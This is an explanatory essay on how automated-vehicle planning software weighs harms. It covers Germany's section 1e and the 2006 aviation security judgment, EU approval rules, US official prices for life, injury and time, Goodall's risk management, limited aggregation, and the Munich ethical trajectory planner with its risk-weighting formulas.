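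The statute doesn't list any characteristics, but the Library of Congress (2021) gives examples in its English summary: age, sex, and physical and mental constitution. These match the examples in rule 9. The ban rules out acting on the preferences for young and high-status people that respondents expressed in the Moral Machine, an online survey about such crashes.

The ban is hard to apply because age also affects a person's chance of surviving a crash. A planner that minimises expected deaths would tend to steer towards a healthy 20-year-old rather than a frail 80-year-old, even if it gave no weight to age itself. Under the ban's wording, this could be either a forbidden weighting by personal characteristics or an accurate prediction of harm to two equally valuable lives. If planners had to ignore frailty, more old people would die.

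In Section 1e, Parliament left out two of the guidelines, the ban on offsetting victims and the protection of non-involved people. When the automation reaches its limits, the car must enter a "minimal risk state", in which it stops somewhere as safe as possible. The federal government's bill defined this state by the safety of other road users and third parties. The act now in force adds the vehicle's occupants.

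### What the clause leaves open

If one option would certainly kill someone and the other would certainly injure someone, the law favours the option that injures. It's less clear what the car should do if it can avoid one death only by causing 20 serious injuries. "Highest priority" could mean a strict ranking, in which case the car should accept the 20 injuries. But the same sentence requires the system to take account of the importance of each interest, which sounds more like weighing them, with life weighted most heavily. The statute also leaves open how to rank injury against property damage. Rule 7 of the guidelines put people's health above property, but the statute explicitly ranks only life.

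This problem gets worse when outcomes are uncertain. If one manoeuvre has a 1 in 10,000 chance of killing someone and the other is certain to break three people's legs, a strict ranking of risks would make the car break the legs. However, the law puts life first in cases of unavoidable *harm*, while it bans weighing personal characteristics in cases of unavoidable *danger*. The ban therefore clearly covers risks, but the ranking may cover only outcomes that are more or less certain, which a car's planning software rarely deals with. The statute also doesn't specify how large a risk to life must be before it comes first.

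On the street with parked vans, harm is avoidable, so the ranking doesn't apply. Only the general duty to avoid and reduce damage remains, which doesn't determine how fast the car should drive. If the life-first rule were applied to the small risks on this street anyway, the car would crawl, as it does under the strict ranking. The Ethics Commission is unlikely to have wanted this. Its test for licensing is whether the cars cause less harm than human drivers, and it accepted that some risk would remain. In a passage on drivers who override the automation, the members wrote that "there is no ethical rule that always places safety before freedom".

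The law doesn't specify where environmental harm ranks either. The bill mentions lower emissions as a benefit that Germany would lose without the law, and the act makes the vehicle's keeper responsible for its environmental compatibility. Neither determines how many seconds a planner should add to a trip to avoid emitting a gram of CO2. The clause doesn't list the legal interests it covers, so the environment may be one of them, but then the only certainty is that it ranks below human life.

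The act does settle one conflict that involves travel time. If the car can continue only by breaking traffic law, it must stop in the minimal risk state and propose a manoeuvre to the technical supervisor. The supervisor may approve the manoeuvre if the car's data are sufficient to judge it and it doesn't endanger road safety. So if a broken-down vehicle blocks a driverless car's path beside a line the car may not cross, the car has to wait for a person to let it pass. In effect, traffic law ranks strictly above travel time until someone intervenes. The supervisor's approval would also free a car stuck like the one Gerdes and Thornton simulated, but the car would be delayed and someone would have to pay the supervisor.

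### The aviation security judgment

The background to the ban on offsetting victims is a court case about shooting down aircraft. Parliament passed the Aviation Security Act after the attacks of 11 September 2001 and a 2003 incident in which an armed man circled over Frankfurt in a hijacked plane. Section 14(3) of the act allowed the armed forces to shoot down an aircraft if someone was going to use it to kill people and there was no other way to stop them. Six people challenged the provision on the grounds that they often flew. The Federal Constitutional Court declared it void in its *Judgment of 15 February 2006* (2006).

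Part of the reasoning concerned the division of powers, because the constitution did not let the armed forces use military weapons in disaster relief. The rest concerned the right to life and human dignity. The passengers and crew could not influence what happened to them, and the state would have treated them as mere objects, "killed as a means to save others". The Federal Constitutional Court also considered several arguments for shooting:

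- The passengers are doomed anyway. The judges answered that life and dignity have the same protection however long a person has left to live. They added that nobody on the ground could usually be sure that the passengers were doomed.
- The passengers accept the risk when they board. The judges called this "an entirely preposterous fiction".
- The state has a duty to protect the people on the ground. The judges accepted the duty, but held that the state may fulfil it only by constitutional means.

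The judges held that shooting down a plane with only attackers on board doesn't violate their dignity, because they are responsible for the danger and can end it by giving up their plan. The judges left open whether someone who shot down a plane with passengers on board would face criminal punishment. They ruled only that parliament may not make such an act lawful in advance.

Similarly, a self-driving car that swerves from three people towards one who was in no danger kills an innocent person to save others, under a rule that somebody approved beforehand. The Ethics Commission acknowledged that lawyers and philosophers disagreed about the judgment, but thought lawmakers should follow it.

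### Counting victims without offsetting them

The Ethics Commission argued that rule 9 can still allow programming that reduces the number of people hurt, because the programmer decides before anyone knows who will be in the crash. In the trolley problem, a thought experiment in which someone can divert a runaway tram from several people onto one, the potential victims are already known. Kirchmair (2023) notes in *How to Regulate Moral Dilemmas Involving Self-Driving Cars* that this problem influenced the Commission's report. The Commission reasoned that if a program lowers everyone's risk equally, it was also in the interest of the eventual victims before anyone could identify them. The members compared this with compulsory vaccination, which harms a few people whom nobody can name in advance but reduces the risk for all.

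The argument requires the program to lower the risk to every road user "in equal measure", and a planner that only compares how many people are at risk can violate this condition. In an invented city, 200,000 people walk and 800,000 travel by car. Crashes kill 20 per million walkers and 10 per million car users a year, which makes 4 + 8 = 12 deaths. Then new software always spares the larger group. Cars often carry several people, while many pedestrians walk alone, so the risk rises to 24 per million for walkers and falls to 4 per million for car users. Total deaths fall by a third, to 4.8 + 3.2 = 8, but the walkers are worse off than before, and the software was never in their interest.

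Taken literally, "in equal measure" would also exclude nearly every safety measure, since few help everyone by the same amount. Requiring only that nobody's risk rises would be easier to meet and would keep the point of the vaccination argument. A manufacturer would still have to show the risks separately for pedestrians, cyclists and car occupants, because the total number of casualties would not show whether risk had shifted from one group to another.

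A defender of the 2006 judgment can object that the Aviation Security Act was also a general rule, made before anyone knew which passengers it would kill. The people who challenged it were ordinary travellers, and a policy of shooting down hijacked planes might have lowered their overall risk of dying in an attack. The judges still focused on the moment of the order, when particular people were on board, and a car's sensors also detect particular people at the moment of a crash.

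The best reply is probably that the cases differ in how certain the death is. Shooting down an airliner kills practically everyone on board, and a minister gives the order for that particular plane. A driving program mostly changes the probability of injury, and nobody orders the death of a particular person. This reply works for small changes in clearance or braking, but not for a swerve that will almost certainly kill a pedestrian on the pavement.

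Another reply, which is weak in German constitutional law, is that the car doesn't use the pedestrian as a means, because the swerve would have saved the three others just as well if the pavement had been empty. The passengers' presence didn't help the air force either, since it only needed to destroy the plane, but the judges still called them a means.

The Ethics Commission considered cases in which several people are already in immediate danger, such as when a car slides on ice towards a group and can only influence whether it hits three of them or one. Requiring the course that kills the fewest people seemed reasonable to the members, but they did not reach a consensus and recommended further study. The line between people already in danger and everyone else is also hard to program, because a planner updates its predictions many times a second. A pedestrian might have a 5% chance of being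 hit if the car keeps its course and a 60% chance if it swerves, and it is unclear whether 5% counts as already being in danger.

Most ways software can reduce the number of victims avoid this dispute. Slowing down near parked vans or braking earlier helps almost everyone nearby and doesn't transfer the danger to anyone in particular. The two sentences in rule 9 are compatible for such programming, but they conflict for a planner that picks the smaller number of victims in each emergency, because that is offsetting. Section 1e repeats neither sentence, so both a planner that counts victims and one that doesn't could satisfy its wording, and a court would have to consult the constitution.

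### The European clause

The German government wanted its act to fill the gap until the European Union had common rules. These came in August 2022 with *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426*, which governs the approval of automated driving systems in fully automated vehicles. It contains the same ban on weighing lives by personal characteristics, but differs from the German clause in other ways.

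The European rules give protecting human life the highest priority in ordinary traffic, not just when harm is unavoidable. A strict reading would again make the car crawl past the vans. But the car must also adapt to the surrounding traffic, for example by not disrupting its flow, and a risk counts as "unreasonable" only if the overall risk is higher than with a human-driven vehicle in comparable conditions. The manufacturer sets the acceptance criteria, taking into account accident data, the performance of competent and careful human drivers, and the state of the technology. In practice this looks more like a threshold than a strict ranking, and the manufacturer has considerable influence over where the threshold is set.

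The European rules also forbid ranking people outside the vehicle below the people inside it. In the hillside example, the car may not favour its passenger over the children, but this doesn't mean the car must drive over the cliff. The clause doesn't cover the number of victims.

The car's strategy for avoiding or softening a collision should also take account of how vulnerable the road users are. It is uncontroversial to treat a pedestrian as more vulnerable than someone inside a car. But when an old pedestrian is more vulnerable than a young one, that vulnerability is a personal characteristic, so another provision may forbid the car from considering it. The planner could perhaps use frailty to predict injuries but not to value lives, though the regulation doesn't make that distinction explicitly.

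An amendment, the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026), left the clause unchanged. It mainly concerns automated valet parking, where a car parks itself, and removes the limit of 1,500 registrations per vehicle type and year for this use. The amendment entered into force on 24 March 2026 (Connected Automated Driving, *New EU rules pave the way for large-scale deployment*, 2026), before UN Regulation No. 185 on automated driving systems, which GlobalAutoRegs (2026) lists as adopted that June.

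The valet-parking rules require the car to minimise its environmental impact by planning an efficient path to the place where people get in or out. It must also stay at or below 30 km/h and avoid every collision with anyone or anything that crosses or blocks its path in the direction of travel. The environmental rule is easy to apply in a car park, because a short, slow route is good for both safety and emissions. On a road, it would need a rank or a weight relative to the car's other goals.

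### How Germany checks compliance

The Kraftfahrt-Bundesamt, the federal motor transport authority, grants the operating permit for a driverless vehicle type. The manufacturer must carry out a risk assessment, show the authority how it did so, and make a binding declaration that the vehicle meets the requirements of section 1e. A separate authority approves the area where the vehicle may drive. The act doesn't prescribe a test for the accident clause. The *Autonome-Fahrzeuge-Genehmigungs-und-Betriebs-Verordnung* (2022), an ordinance from the Bundesministerium für Digitales und Verkehr, contains more detailed approval rules. Parliament last amended it in May 2026.

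Parts of the clause would be fairly easy to test in simulation. An inspector could run the same emergency twice, once with a parked van and once with an expensive sports car, and check that the car protects the pedestrian both times. To test the ban on personal characteristics, the inspector could replace an adult with a child. A different manoeuvre wouldn't prove a violation, though, because children also move differently. The inspector would need to see both the planner's predictions and the values it assigns to each harm, since the predictions alone may have changed. If the choice were between 20 injuries and one death, the inspector would have no agreed right answer to compare the result with.

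In February 2026, the industry association Bitkom asked in *Rechtsrahmen für autonomes Fahren zukunftsfest gestalten* for a simpler procedure when an operator extends its area to neighbouring streets without changing how it uses the vehicles or its safety concept. It argued that such an extension can currently amount to a new approval, with a full set of revised documents. The proposal would save a lot of paperwork, but it would also carry the planner's existing trade-offs onto new streets, where the mix of pedestrians, cyclists and cars may differ.

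After an accident, near miss or unplanned swerve, the vehicle's keeper must have a record of 13 types of data, including position, speed, acceleration and software version. People with a legal claim from an accident can demand the data they need for it, and the authority may share non-personal data with universities for research. None of the 13 types expressly includes the trajectories the planner rejected or the scores it gave them, so the record may show that a car swerved at 40 km/h without showing the alternatives it rejected. Rule 12 of the Ethics Commission had called for public guidance on how to program the vehicles, with review by an independent body. The declaration required by section 1e goes to the authority and into the operating manual, but it only has to confirm that the vehicle meets the requirements and doesn't have to explain how its software ranks one harm against another.

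## Official prices for deaths, injuries, time and carbon

Germany's statute puts human life first but doesn't set a price on life or anything else it is weighed against. Transport departments publish such prices because they have to decide which roads to build and which safety rules to adopt. The US Department of Transportation (USDOT) has a dollar price for a death, for each grade of injury and for an hour of travel time, and until May 2025 it also had one for a tonne of carbon dioxide. A self-driving car's planning software could use these prices as the weights in a weighted sum, although USDOT chose them for public spending and regulation.

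USDOT's *Preparing a Benefit-Cost Analysis for the BUILD Discretionary Grant Program* (2026), a set of slides for grant applicants, shows how the prices work. An invented $50 million project upgrades two miles of railway track and separates the road from the railway at a level crossing. Seven people have died at the crossing in ten years, and 1,000 cars a day wait there for two minutes on average. Preventing 0.7 deaths a year at $13.7 million each is worth $9.59 million a year. The time saved each year is worth

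1,000 cars × 1.52 people × 2/60 hours × $21.80 × 365 days = $403,155

Over ten years, at a discount rate of 7% a year, the benefits are 1.4 times the costs. The ratio matters because USDOT normally doesn't give BUILD grants to projects whose costs are likely to exceed their benefits.

### What the price of a death measures

The official price of a death is called the value of a statistical life. USDOT's *Revised Departmental Guidance 2016* (2016) defines it as the amount people would be willing to pay for small reductions in risk that together prevent one expected death. It does not measure what a person would pay to avoid certain death. If 10,000 people would each pay $1,000 to lower their annual risk of dying by 1 in 10,000, together they would pay $10 million to prevent one expected death, so the value of a statistical life would be $10 million.

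USDOT infers the amount from wages. Employers have to pay more for dangerous jobs, and economists estimate how much more after allowing for other differences between the jobs. In 2013 USDOT considered 15 studies that used a national count of deaths at work. It left out six, two of them because their estimates of $21.7 million and $36.2 million seemed implausibly high, and averaged the other nine to get $9.1 million in 2012 dollars. Those nine included estimates of $7.2 million and $12.8 million, so the average is fairly rough. The average is also based on workers who accept a risk in return for pay, whereas a pedestrian gets nothing for the risk from a passing car.

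USDOT has since adjusted the figure for prices and incomes. It is now $14.2 million in 2025 dollars, according to the department's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021), a web page it keeps up to date. USDOT applies the same value to everyone, regardless of age or income, which is consistent with the German ban on weighing lives by personal characteristics.

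The 2016 guidance warns that a constant value is "not appropriate for substantially larger risks". People can't keep paying in proportion to the risk once the payment takes up a large part of their income. The price therefore suits the tiny risks on the street with parked vans much better than a crash that will almost certainly kill somebody.

### Injuries and travel time

USDOT values each injury as a fraction of a death. The table uses the fractions in *Federal Motor Carrier Safety Administration Crash Cost Methodology 2025* (2025), from the American regulator of trucks and buses, and a value of $13.7 million per death in 2024 dollars.

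| Injury grade | Fraction of a death | Price | Number equal to one death |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minor | 0.003 | $41,100 | 333 |
| Moderate | 0.047 | $643,900 | 21 |
| Serious | 0.105 | $1,438,500 | 9.5 |
| Severe | 0.266 | $3,644,200 | 3.8 |
| Critical | 0.593 | $8,124,100 | 1.7 |

The fractions cover only the loss of health and quality of life. FMCSA adds medical bills, lost work and legal costs separately, so the full cost of an injury is higher.

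A planner that predicts a minor injury when the real one is moderate underprices it by a factor of about 16. Police reports have a similar problem, because they use broader injury grades than doctors do. To price these grades, USDOT (2024) averaged over the medical grades that each one usually contains, which gave $1,254,700 in 2023 dollars for an "incapacitating" injury. An average like this would probably suit a planner too, since the exact injury can't be known before the impact.

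Travel time needs a price partly because safety rules sometimes slow people down, according to USDOT's *Revised Departmental Guidance on Valuation of Travel Time in Economic Analysis*. USDOT sets the price as a percentage of hourly income. The current figure for car travel is $21.80 per person per hour in 2024 dollars, so the calculations here also use the 2024 value for a death.

The price also depends on what the person is doing. In the 2024 list, an hour of ordinary travel costs $21.10, while an hour of walking or waiting costs $38.80. A pedestrian who waits ten seconds at the kerb for a car to pass therefore loses about as much as a passenger delayed by 18 seconds. A planner that counted only its own passengers' time would leave out the pedestrian's loss.

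### Carbon after 2025

The 2024 list priced a tonne of CO2 at $246 for emissions in 2025 and $250 for emissions in 2026, both in 2023 dollars. The figures came from an Environmental Protection Agency estimate of the future damage from each extra tonne, known as the social cost of carbon. USDOT removed them in May 2025. Its *Preparing a Benefit-Cost Analysis for the Nationally Significant Multimodal Freight and Highway* (2026) cites an executive order called "Unleashing American Energy" and a White House budget office memorandum as the reasons. The department no longer recommends that applicants put a money value on greenhouse gases.

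American policy still prices air pollution that harms people's lungs. In the 2024 list, a tonne of fine particles emitted in 2026 cost $1,029,700, or about a dollar a gram. But CO2 no longer has a price, so its weight in a weighted sum is zero.

California still prices CO2 at $48 a ton in its own values, compared with $0 in the federal ones, according to Caltrans (2026), the state's transport department. Britain also prices deaths, injuries, time and carbon when it appraises transport schemes, but in 2021 its government based the carbon values on the cost of cutting emissions enough to meet national targets. Carbon values set this way rise when the targets become stricter, even if the estimate of climate damage stays the same.

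Bringing back the old American carbon price would also involve choosing a discount rate. The 2024 guidance discounted climate damage by 2% a year, but USDOT now uses 7% for all benefits. Damage 50 years away counts for 37% of its full value at 2% and about 3% at 7%.

### Pricing the four options

The table below shows the cost in cents, at these prices, of each of the four ways of driving 500 m past the parked vans. It assumes one person in the car and values every serious injury at 0.105 of the price of a death. It leaves out CO2, which has no federal price.

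| Option | Deaths | Serious injuries | Time | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: 20 km/h | 1.37 | 2.88 | 54.50 | 58.75 |
| B: 30 km/h | 5.48 | 8.63 | 36.33 | 50.44 |
| C: 50 km/h | 41.10 | 28.77 | 21.80 | 91.67 |
| D: 30 km/h, more clearance | 6.85 | 2.88 | 36.33 | 46.06 |

Option D wins, and B comes second. The old carbon price of $250 a tonne would add 1.75 cents to A, 1.5 cents to B and D, and 1.38 cents to C. Only the differences affect the choice, and the largest is less than half a cent. C emits 5 grams less CO2 than D, but that would make C the winner only if CO2 cost more than about $91,000 a tonne. The dispute between Washington and California therefore does not affect this decision, though emissions may or may not belong in other choices the car makes.

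The choice between B and D depends on how severe the injuries are. D prevents 40 injuries for each additional death, so it ranks higher if an injury counts for more than 1/40 (0.025) of a death. A moderate injury counts for 0.047, so D ranks higher if the injuries are moderate, but B ranks higher if they are all minor. B ranks higher in both cases under the strict ranking.

The number of people in the car matters even more, because the price of time is per person. Suppose the risks stay the same however many people are on board. With four passengers, D costs slightly less than C. With five, C costs less and the car drives past the vans at 50 km/h, because the 24 seconds each passenger saves are now together worth more than the additional deaths and injuries. An empty car would choose A, unless someone was waiting for it. Anyone stepping out between the vans would therefore be in more danger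 from a full car than from an empty one, and a planner that only adds up the costs would not correct for this.

### What the prices imply

Official prices put one death at $13.7 million and one hour of travel time at $21.80, so a death is equivalent to about 628,000 hours, or roughly 72 years, of travel time. That is close to a whole lifetime, though this seems to be a coincidence. It is well below the 317 years at which A would rank above B on deaths and time alone.

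Preventing the same death is worth as much as saving 24 seconds on each of 94 million trips. In 2023 dollars and at the former carbon price, it was worth as much as avoiding about 53,000 tonnes of CO2.

The ratio also changes over time. Goodall quoted prices from USDOT's 2015 guidance of $9.4 million per death and $13.30 per hour, which made a death worth about 707,000 hours. If both hourly prices cover the same kind of travel, the number of hours a death is worth has fallen by about 11% since then. A car whose software followed these prices would have become slightly less cautious without any public decision that it should.

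A planner can use prices to settle some questions that the German statute leaves open. At the American prices, twenty serious injuries count as much as 2.1 deaths, so a planner that followed those prices would cause one death to avoid the injuries. It would also prefer a 1 in 10,000 chance of killing someone to breaking three people's legs for certain. Even if each broken leg counted as only a moderate injury, the three would cost about 1,400 times as much as the risk. A German court might well see the first choice as a violation of the rule that life comes first.

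### Goodall's case for risk management

*Away from Trolley Problems and Toward Risk Management* (Goodall, 2016) bases its case for pricing on the uncertainty of real traffic. A car may estimate a 90% chance that a pedestrian is on the pavement ahead and a 70% chance that she will run into the road. It then has to compare that danger with the small chance that another vehicle is in its blind spot. Risk management compares the two by multiplying each outcome's severity by its probability, the formula from Goodall's 2014 paper.

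One of Goodall's examples comes from a Google patent. A car has stopped behind a large truck that hides the traffic light, and it could move into the left lane for a better view. The patent gives hitting a pedestrian a magnitude of 100,000 and a probability of 0.001%, which multiply to a penalty of 1. The penalties for being hit by the truck, by an oncoming vehicle and from behind are 0.5, 2 and 3. If the car had planned to turn right, changing lanes would also interfere with the turn, which has a penalty of 50. The inconvenience of missing the turn therefore counts for far more than all the crash risks together, which total 6.5.

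Goodall stresses that these numbers are only examples, but they show why comparing them with official prices would be useful. In the patent, hitting a pedestrian is as bad as interfering with 2,000 right turns. If the pedestrian suffers a serious injury priced at $1.44 million, each disrupted turn would cost about $720, the price of 33 hours of one passenger's time. That is far too high for a detour round the block, but this is hard to notice when the weights have no units.

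Goodall sees this transparency as a major advantage. After a crash, investigators could use the calculation to trace why the car behaved as it did, and engineers or regulators could then adjust the magnitudes. Risk management also always gives the car an action to take, whereas fixed rules may conflict and cause it to stop on a fast road.

He also uses probability to criticise Gerdes and Thornton's order of priority for collisions. A car that followed it literally might accelerate for a 1% chance of avoiding a collision, rather than brake and have a gentle one. A planner that multiplies severity by probability would brake. His criticism seems right, and it is a serious objection to any ranking based only on whether a collision happens.

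Goodall doesn't think risk management solves everything. A car that minimises total harm, and has to hit one of two motorcyclists, will always choose the one wearing a helmet. Such a car can also shift risk from one group of road users to another without anyone's consent. He warns that the value of a statistical life doesn't let anyone legally kill a person by paying $9.4 million. Most people also don't compare the cost of rescuing trapped miners with the official price of their lives.

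He suggests solving this last problem by making the price of a life rise steeply as death becomes more likely. That would protect people in immediate danger, but it can also lead to more expected deaths. In an invented formula, for example, a risk p to one person counts as p × (1 + 9p) lives, so certain death counts ten times as much as it does at the normal price. If the car must either kill one person for certain or expose five people to a 30% risk each, the first option counts as 10 lives and the second as 5 × 0.3 × 3.7, or 5.55. The car chooses the second, although it leads to 1.5 expected deaths instead of one.

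### Small benefits to many people

A more basic objection is that small benefits to many people shouldn't add up to outweigh a death. Over a billion trips past the vans, D saves each passenger 30 seconds per trip compared with A, a total of 8.3 million hours worth $182 million. D also causes four more deaths, which cost $55 million, and the same number of serious injuries. At official prices, the car should therefore choose D.

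The stronger defence of trading some safety for time is that refusing every such trade leads back to the strict ranking. People also make these trades themselves, for example when they cross the road where they are instead of walking to the next crossing. It is weaker to argue that 30 seconds is too short to matter. If that were true, the car should drive at 20 km/h, as the objector argues. It is also doubtful, because ten such streets on one trip would add five minutes.

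Some philosophers, notably Frances Kamm and Alex Voorhoeve, defend a middle position called limited aggregation. In one of Kamm's examples, a rescuer can save only one of two people, and saving the second would also cure a third person's sore throat. Kamm argues that the sore throat shouldn't decide who lives. Lesser harms can still count, however, since it could be right to save many people from paralysis rather than one person from death.

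Voorhoeve turned this idea into a procedure. Everyone affected by a choice has a claim to help, and the claim is stronger the more that person stands to lose. A claim counts only if it is strong enough compared with the strongest competing claim, and the right option is the one with the greatest total of claims that count. Roughly, a claim is strong enough if a person could reasonably put avoiding her own loss ahead of saving a stranger's life. She might be allowed to do this to save her leg, but not to avoid a 30-second delay.

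For a self-driving car choosing between harms that are certain to happen, this would mean that enough injuries could outweigh a death, but no number of delays could. The car could cause one death to prevent 20 terrible injuries, but not to get people home half a minute earlier, however many people that helped. The result looks like a rulebook with two tiers, where deaths and serious injuries are weighed against each other in the upper tier and time is in the lower one.

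Like tolerances, it can also produce a circular ranking. Suppose a car must cause either one death, 20 serious injuries or 1,000 minor injuries. Suppose also that each grade of harm is close enough to the next to be weighed against it, but a minor injury is too small to be weighed against a death. With the official fractions, 20 serious injuries are worse than one death (2.1 against 1), and 1,000 minor injuries are worse than 20 serious ones (3 against 2.1). But one death is worse than any number of minor injuries, so no option is the least bad. Voorhoeve avoids this by judging all the options together, and accepts that the choice between two of them can then depend on a third.

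### Does limited aggregation work for risks?

Nobody on the street with parked vans faces certain death, so it matters whether a claim depends on the harm that eventually happens or on the risk beforehand.

If it depends on the eventual harm, limited aggregation makes the car crawl, just as the strict ranking does. Over a billion trips, choosing D instead of A will almost certainly kill somebody. That person's claim to life is far stronger than any passenger's claim to 30 seconds, so the delays don't count and the car must choose A.

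If the strength of a person's claim depends on their risk before the trip, the car can drive normally (D). On a single trip, D adds 4 in a billion to the risk of death, which is worth about 5 cents even if one pedestrian bears all of it. The 30 seconds D saves the passenger are worth 18 cents. The two claims are similar in strength, so both count and D is the better option, as it was with official prices.

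This second version seems more sensible for ordinary driving, but it goes wrong when a large risk to one person must be weighed against tiny risks to many people. Suppose a manufacturer has time to fix only one of two software faults. The first will certainly kill one particular person. The second gives each of 100 million people a one-in-a-million chance of dying, so about 100 of them will die. If a one-in-a-million risk is too small to count against certain death, the manufacturer must fix the first fault and let about 100 people die. Pricing avoids this mistake because it counts 100 expected deaths as 100 deaths.

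Limited aggregation and official prices would rarely lead to different decisions about travel time in an emergency. At official prices, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth about 6,300 hours of travel time, while braking delays a few people by a few seconds, so the car would brake under either method.

Official prices and limited aggregation can disagree when a car holds up a great many people. Suppose a self-driving car has stopped across a busy road and is shielding an injured person from traffic. If it stays, 10,000 people each lose half an hour, or 5,000 hours in total. If it moves, the injured person's risk of death rises by half a percentage point, which official prices value at about 3,100 hours, so by those prices the car should move. Most people would probably want it to stay, and limited aggregation explains why: nobody's half-hour is comparable to a 1 in 200 chance of being killed.

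A designer could combine the two by using official prices for everyday risks and ignoring travel time once any one person's added risk of death exceeds a published limit. The limit would be somewhat arbitrary. But a limit of 1 in 10,000, for example, is more than 3,000 times the largest risk of death in the four options, so it would not change how the car ordinarily drives past parked vans.

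## The Munich planner that weighs risk to each road user

A planner that follows official prices adds up everyone's losses, so it would drive faster past the parked vans when the car is full. Researchers at the Technical University of Munich instead built a planner that keeps a separate risk for each person near the car. The preprint *An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles* (Geisslinger, Poszler and Lienkamp, 2022) described the planner, and *Nature Machine Intelligence* published the paper in 2023. Geisslinger's dissertation, *An Ethical and Risk-aware Framework for Motion Planning of Autonomous Vehicles* (2024), added detail and changed some of the settings.

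The team wanted to follow the 2020 recommendations of a European Commission expert group. As Geisslinger and colleagues summarise them, the experts treated crash dilemmas as extreme cases of everyday risk management and wanted "shared ethical principles" to guide both. They also asked that pedestrians and cyclists get similar protection to other road users.

### From a path to a risk for each person

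For each candidate path, the planner estimates the risk to each road user over the next two seconds. It then sorts the paths into four levels: physically impossible, heading for a collision, above a limit on risk, and valid. It scores only the paths in the best non-empty level and follows the one with the lowest score.

The planner estimates the probability of a collision using a neural network that predicts where each road user will be at every tenth of a second. The network bases its predictions on a map and up to two seconds of past movement. Each prediction is a bell-shaped spread of probability around the most likely position, and the planner adds up the probability that falls within the space the car will occupy.

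Harm depends mainly on how much a collision changes a person's speed. If road users A and B collide, the change for A is

Δv_A = m_B / (m_A + m_B) × √(v_A² + v_B² − 2 × v_A × v_B × cos α)

where m is mass, v is speed and α is the angle between their directions of travel. The square root is the speed at which they hit each other, and the lighter of the two takes the larger share of it. Suppose a 1,500 kg car at 10 m/s runs into the back of a cyclist at 5 m/s who weighs 90 kg with the bicycle. The cyclist's speed changes by 4.7 m/s and the car's by 0.3 m/s.

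A curve converts this change into a harm between 0 and 1:

H = 1 / (1 + e^(c0 − c1 × Δv − c_area))

H is the estimated probability of a serious or worse injury. It does not account for property damage, age or gender. The team fitted the constants to American crash records, with separate curves for people inside vehicles and for pedestrians and cyclists. The constant c_area depends on which part of a vehicle is hit.

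Geisslinger and colleagues deliberately left open whether death is worse than an injury that limits someone for life. On their scale, a crash certain to kill and one certain to cause a serious injury both score 1. The planner therefore can't apply the German rule that puts life first, and it differs greatly from the official American values, which count a serious injury as about a tenth of a death.

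Like Goodall's formula, the planner multiplies the probability of a collision by the harm, R = p × H. Each person's risk is the highest value along the path. But the planner calculates risks only for road users it has detected. On the street with parked vans, a pedestrian hidden behind a van has no predicted position and so adds nothing to the risk, however fast the car is going. If nobody is in sight, the risk calculation doesn't make the car slow down for the vans.

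### Four ways to compare the risks

The planner combines four principles in a weighted sum. For n road users with risks R1 to Rn, the terms are:

- Lowest total risk: J_B = (R1 + … + Rn) / n
- Equality: J_E = the average of |Ri − Rj| over all pairs of road users
- Protection of the worst off: J_M = (the largest H)^γ, with γ at least 1
- Responsibility: J_R = r1 × R1 + … + rn × Rn, with each r at least 0 and less than 1

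In the dissertation's version, the score for risk is

J_risk = w_B × J_B + w_E × J_E + w_M × J_M − (w_B / n) × J_R

No term works well alone. In one of Geisslinger's examples, the choice is between certain, maximal harm to two people and a 10% chance that one of them suffers a harm of 0.1. A planner using only the equality term would choose the first option because both people fare equally badly. The third term comes from the philosopher John Rawls's idea of judging a society by how its worst-off members fare. It counts only the greatest possible harm, however unlikely, so a planner using it alone would accept a certain harm of 0.8 to avoid a one-in-a-million chance of 0.9.

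The responsibility term gives less weight to the risk faced by someone who causes the danger. The planner works out the area each road user can reach without breaking traffic rules, and holds a person responsible for a collision outside that area. One aim is to discourage pedestrians from stepping into the road and relying on the car to stop. Geisslinger and colleagues acknowledge that the software can't tell a careless pedestrian from one who is fleeing danger. A child who runs out between parked vehicles might also count as responsible, which seems a poor reason to give her risk less weight.

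The other terms can conflict. In a hypothetical case, a car can either pass a cyclist closely or cross the centre line and risk colliding with an oncoming driver.

| | Close pass | Wide pass |
|---|---|---|
| Risk to the cyclist | 0.008 | 0.001 |
| Risk to the car's occupant | 0 | 0.005 |
| Risk to the oncoming driver | 0 | 0.005 |
| Average risk (J_B) | 0.0027 | 0.0037 |
| Average difference (J_E) | 0.0053 | 0.0027 |
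| Greatest possible harm | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The close pass has the lower total risk, but the wide pass spreads the risk more evenly. If all principles have equal weight, the car chooses the wide pass. If total risk counts for more than about 2.7 times as much as equality, it chooses the close pass, and the cyclist bears all the risk. *Considering Perspectives for Automated Driving Ethics* (Tolksdorf, Tejada and colleagues, 2026) mentions a published objection that the Munich planner takes some principles out of context and that they can directly oppose each other. The weights settle such conflicts, so the objection is really about who sets the weights and on what grounds.

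Equal weights can also favor a path that raises one person's risk and helps no one. Suppose one path gives two people risks of 0.010 and 0.002, and a second path raises the lower risk to 0.006. The average risk rises by 0.002, but the difference falls by 0.004, so the second path scores better. In general, raising the safest person's risk changes the score by (w_B − 2 × w_E) / n for each unit of added risk. The score therefore improves whenever the weight on equality is more than half the weight on total risk. Philosophers call this levelling down, and it is a standard objection to valuing equality for its own sake.

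### Adding travel time and a limit on risk

Risk then competes with progress and comfort. If at least one path stays within the maximum acceptable risk, R_max, the planner considers only such paths and minimises

J_total = a × J_risk + b × J_mobility + c × J_comfort

where a, b and c are further weights. If every path exceeds the limit, it minimises J_risk alone. Geisslinger and colleagues illustrate the limit with a car behind cyclists. Overtaking would exceed R_max, so the car stays behind them, however much time it loses.

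Passengers' time can therefore justify some added risk to a cyclist, but only up to the limit. The team didn't give the limit a value. They suggest today's risk from human drivers as a first indication, but expect the public to accept self-driving cars only if they are considerably safer than human drivers.

### Who chose the weights

The 2022 paper used equal weights as an example and left the real choice to a future social consensus. Geisslinger then ran an online survey, the Ethical Vehicle Experiment, to find weights for total risk, equality and the worst off. It asked nine questions about two unnamed people, with no mention of cars. In one of them, the options were:

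- Person 1 has an 80% chance of a harm of 0.6, and person 2 is safe.
- Person 1 has a 70% chance of a harm of 0.4, and person 2 has a 20% chance of a harm of 1.

Both options have an average risk of 0.24. The second is more equal, with a difference of 0.08 instead of 0.48, but its greatest possible harm is 1 instead of 0.6. Someone who chooses it gives equality more weight than protecting the worst off. Each answer rules out some combinations of weights, and software finds the combination that best fits all nine.

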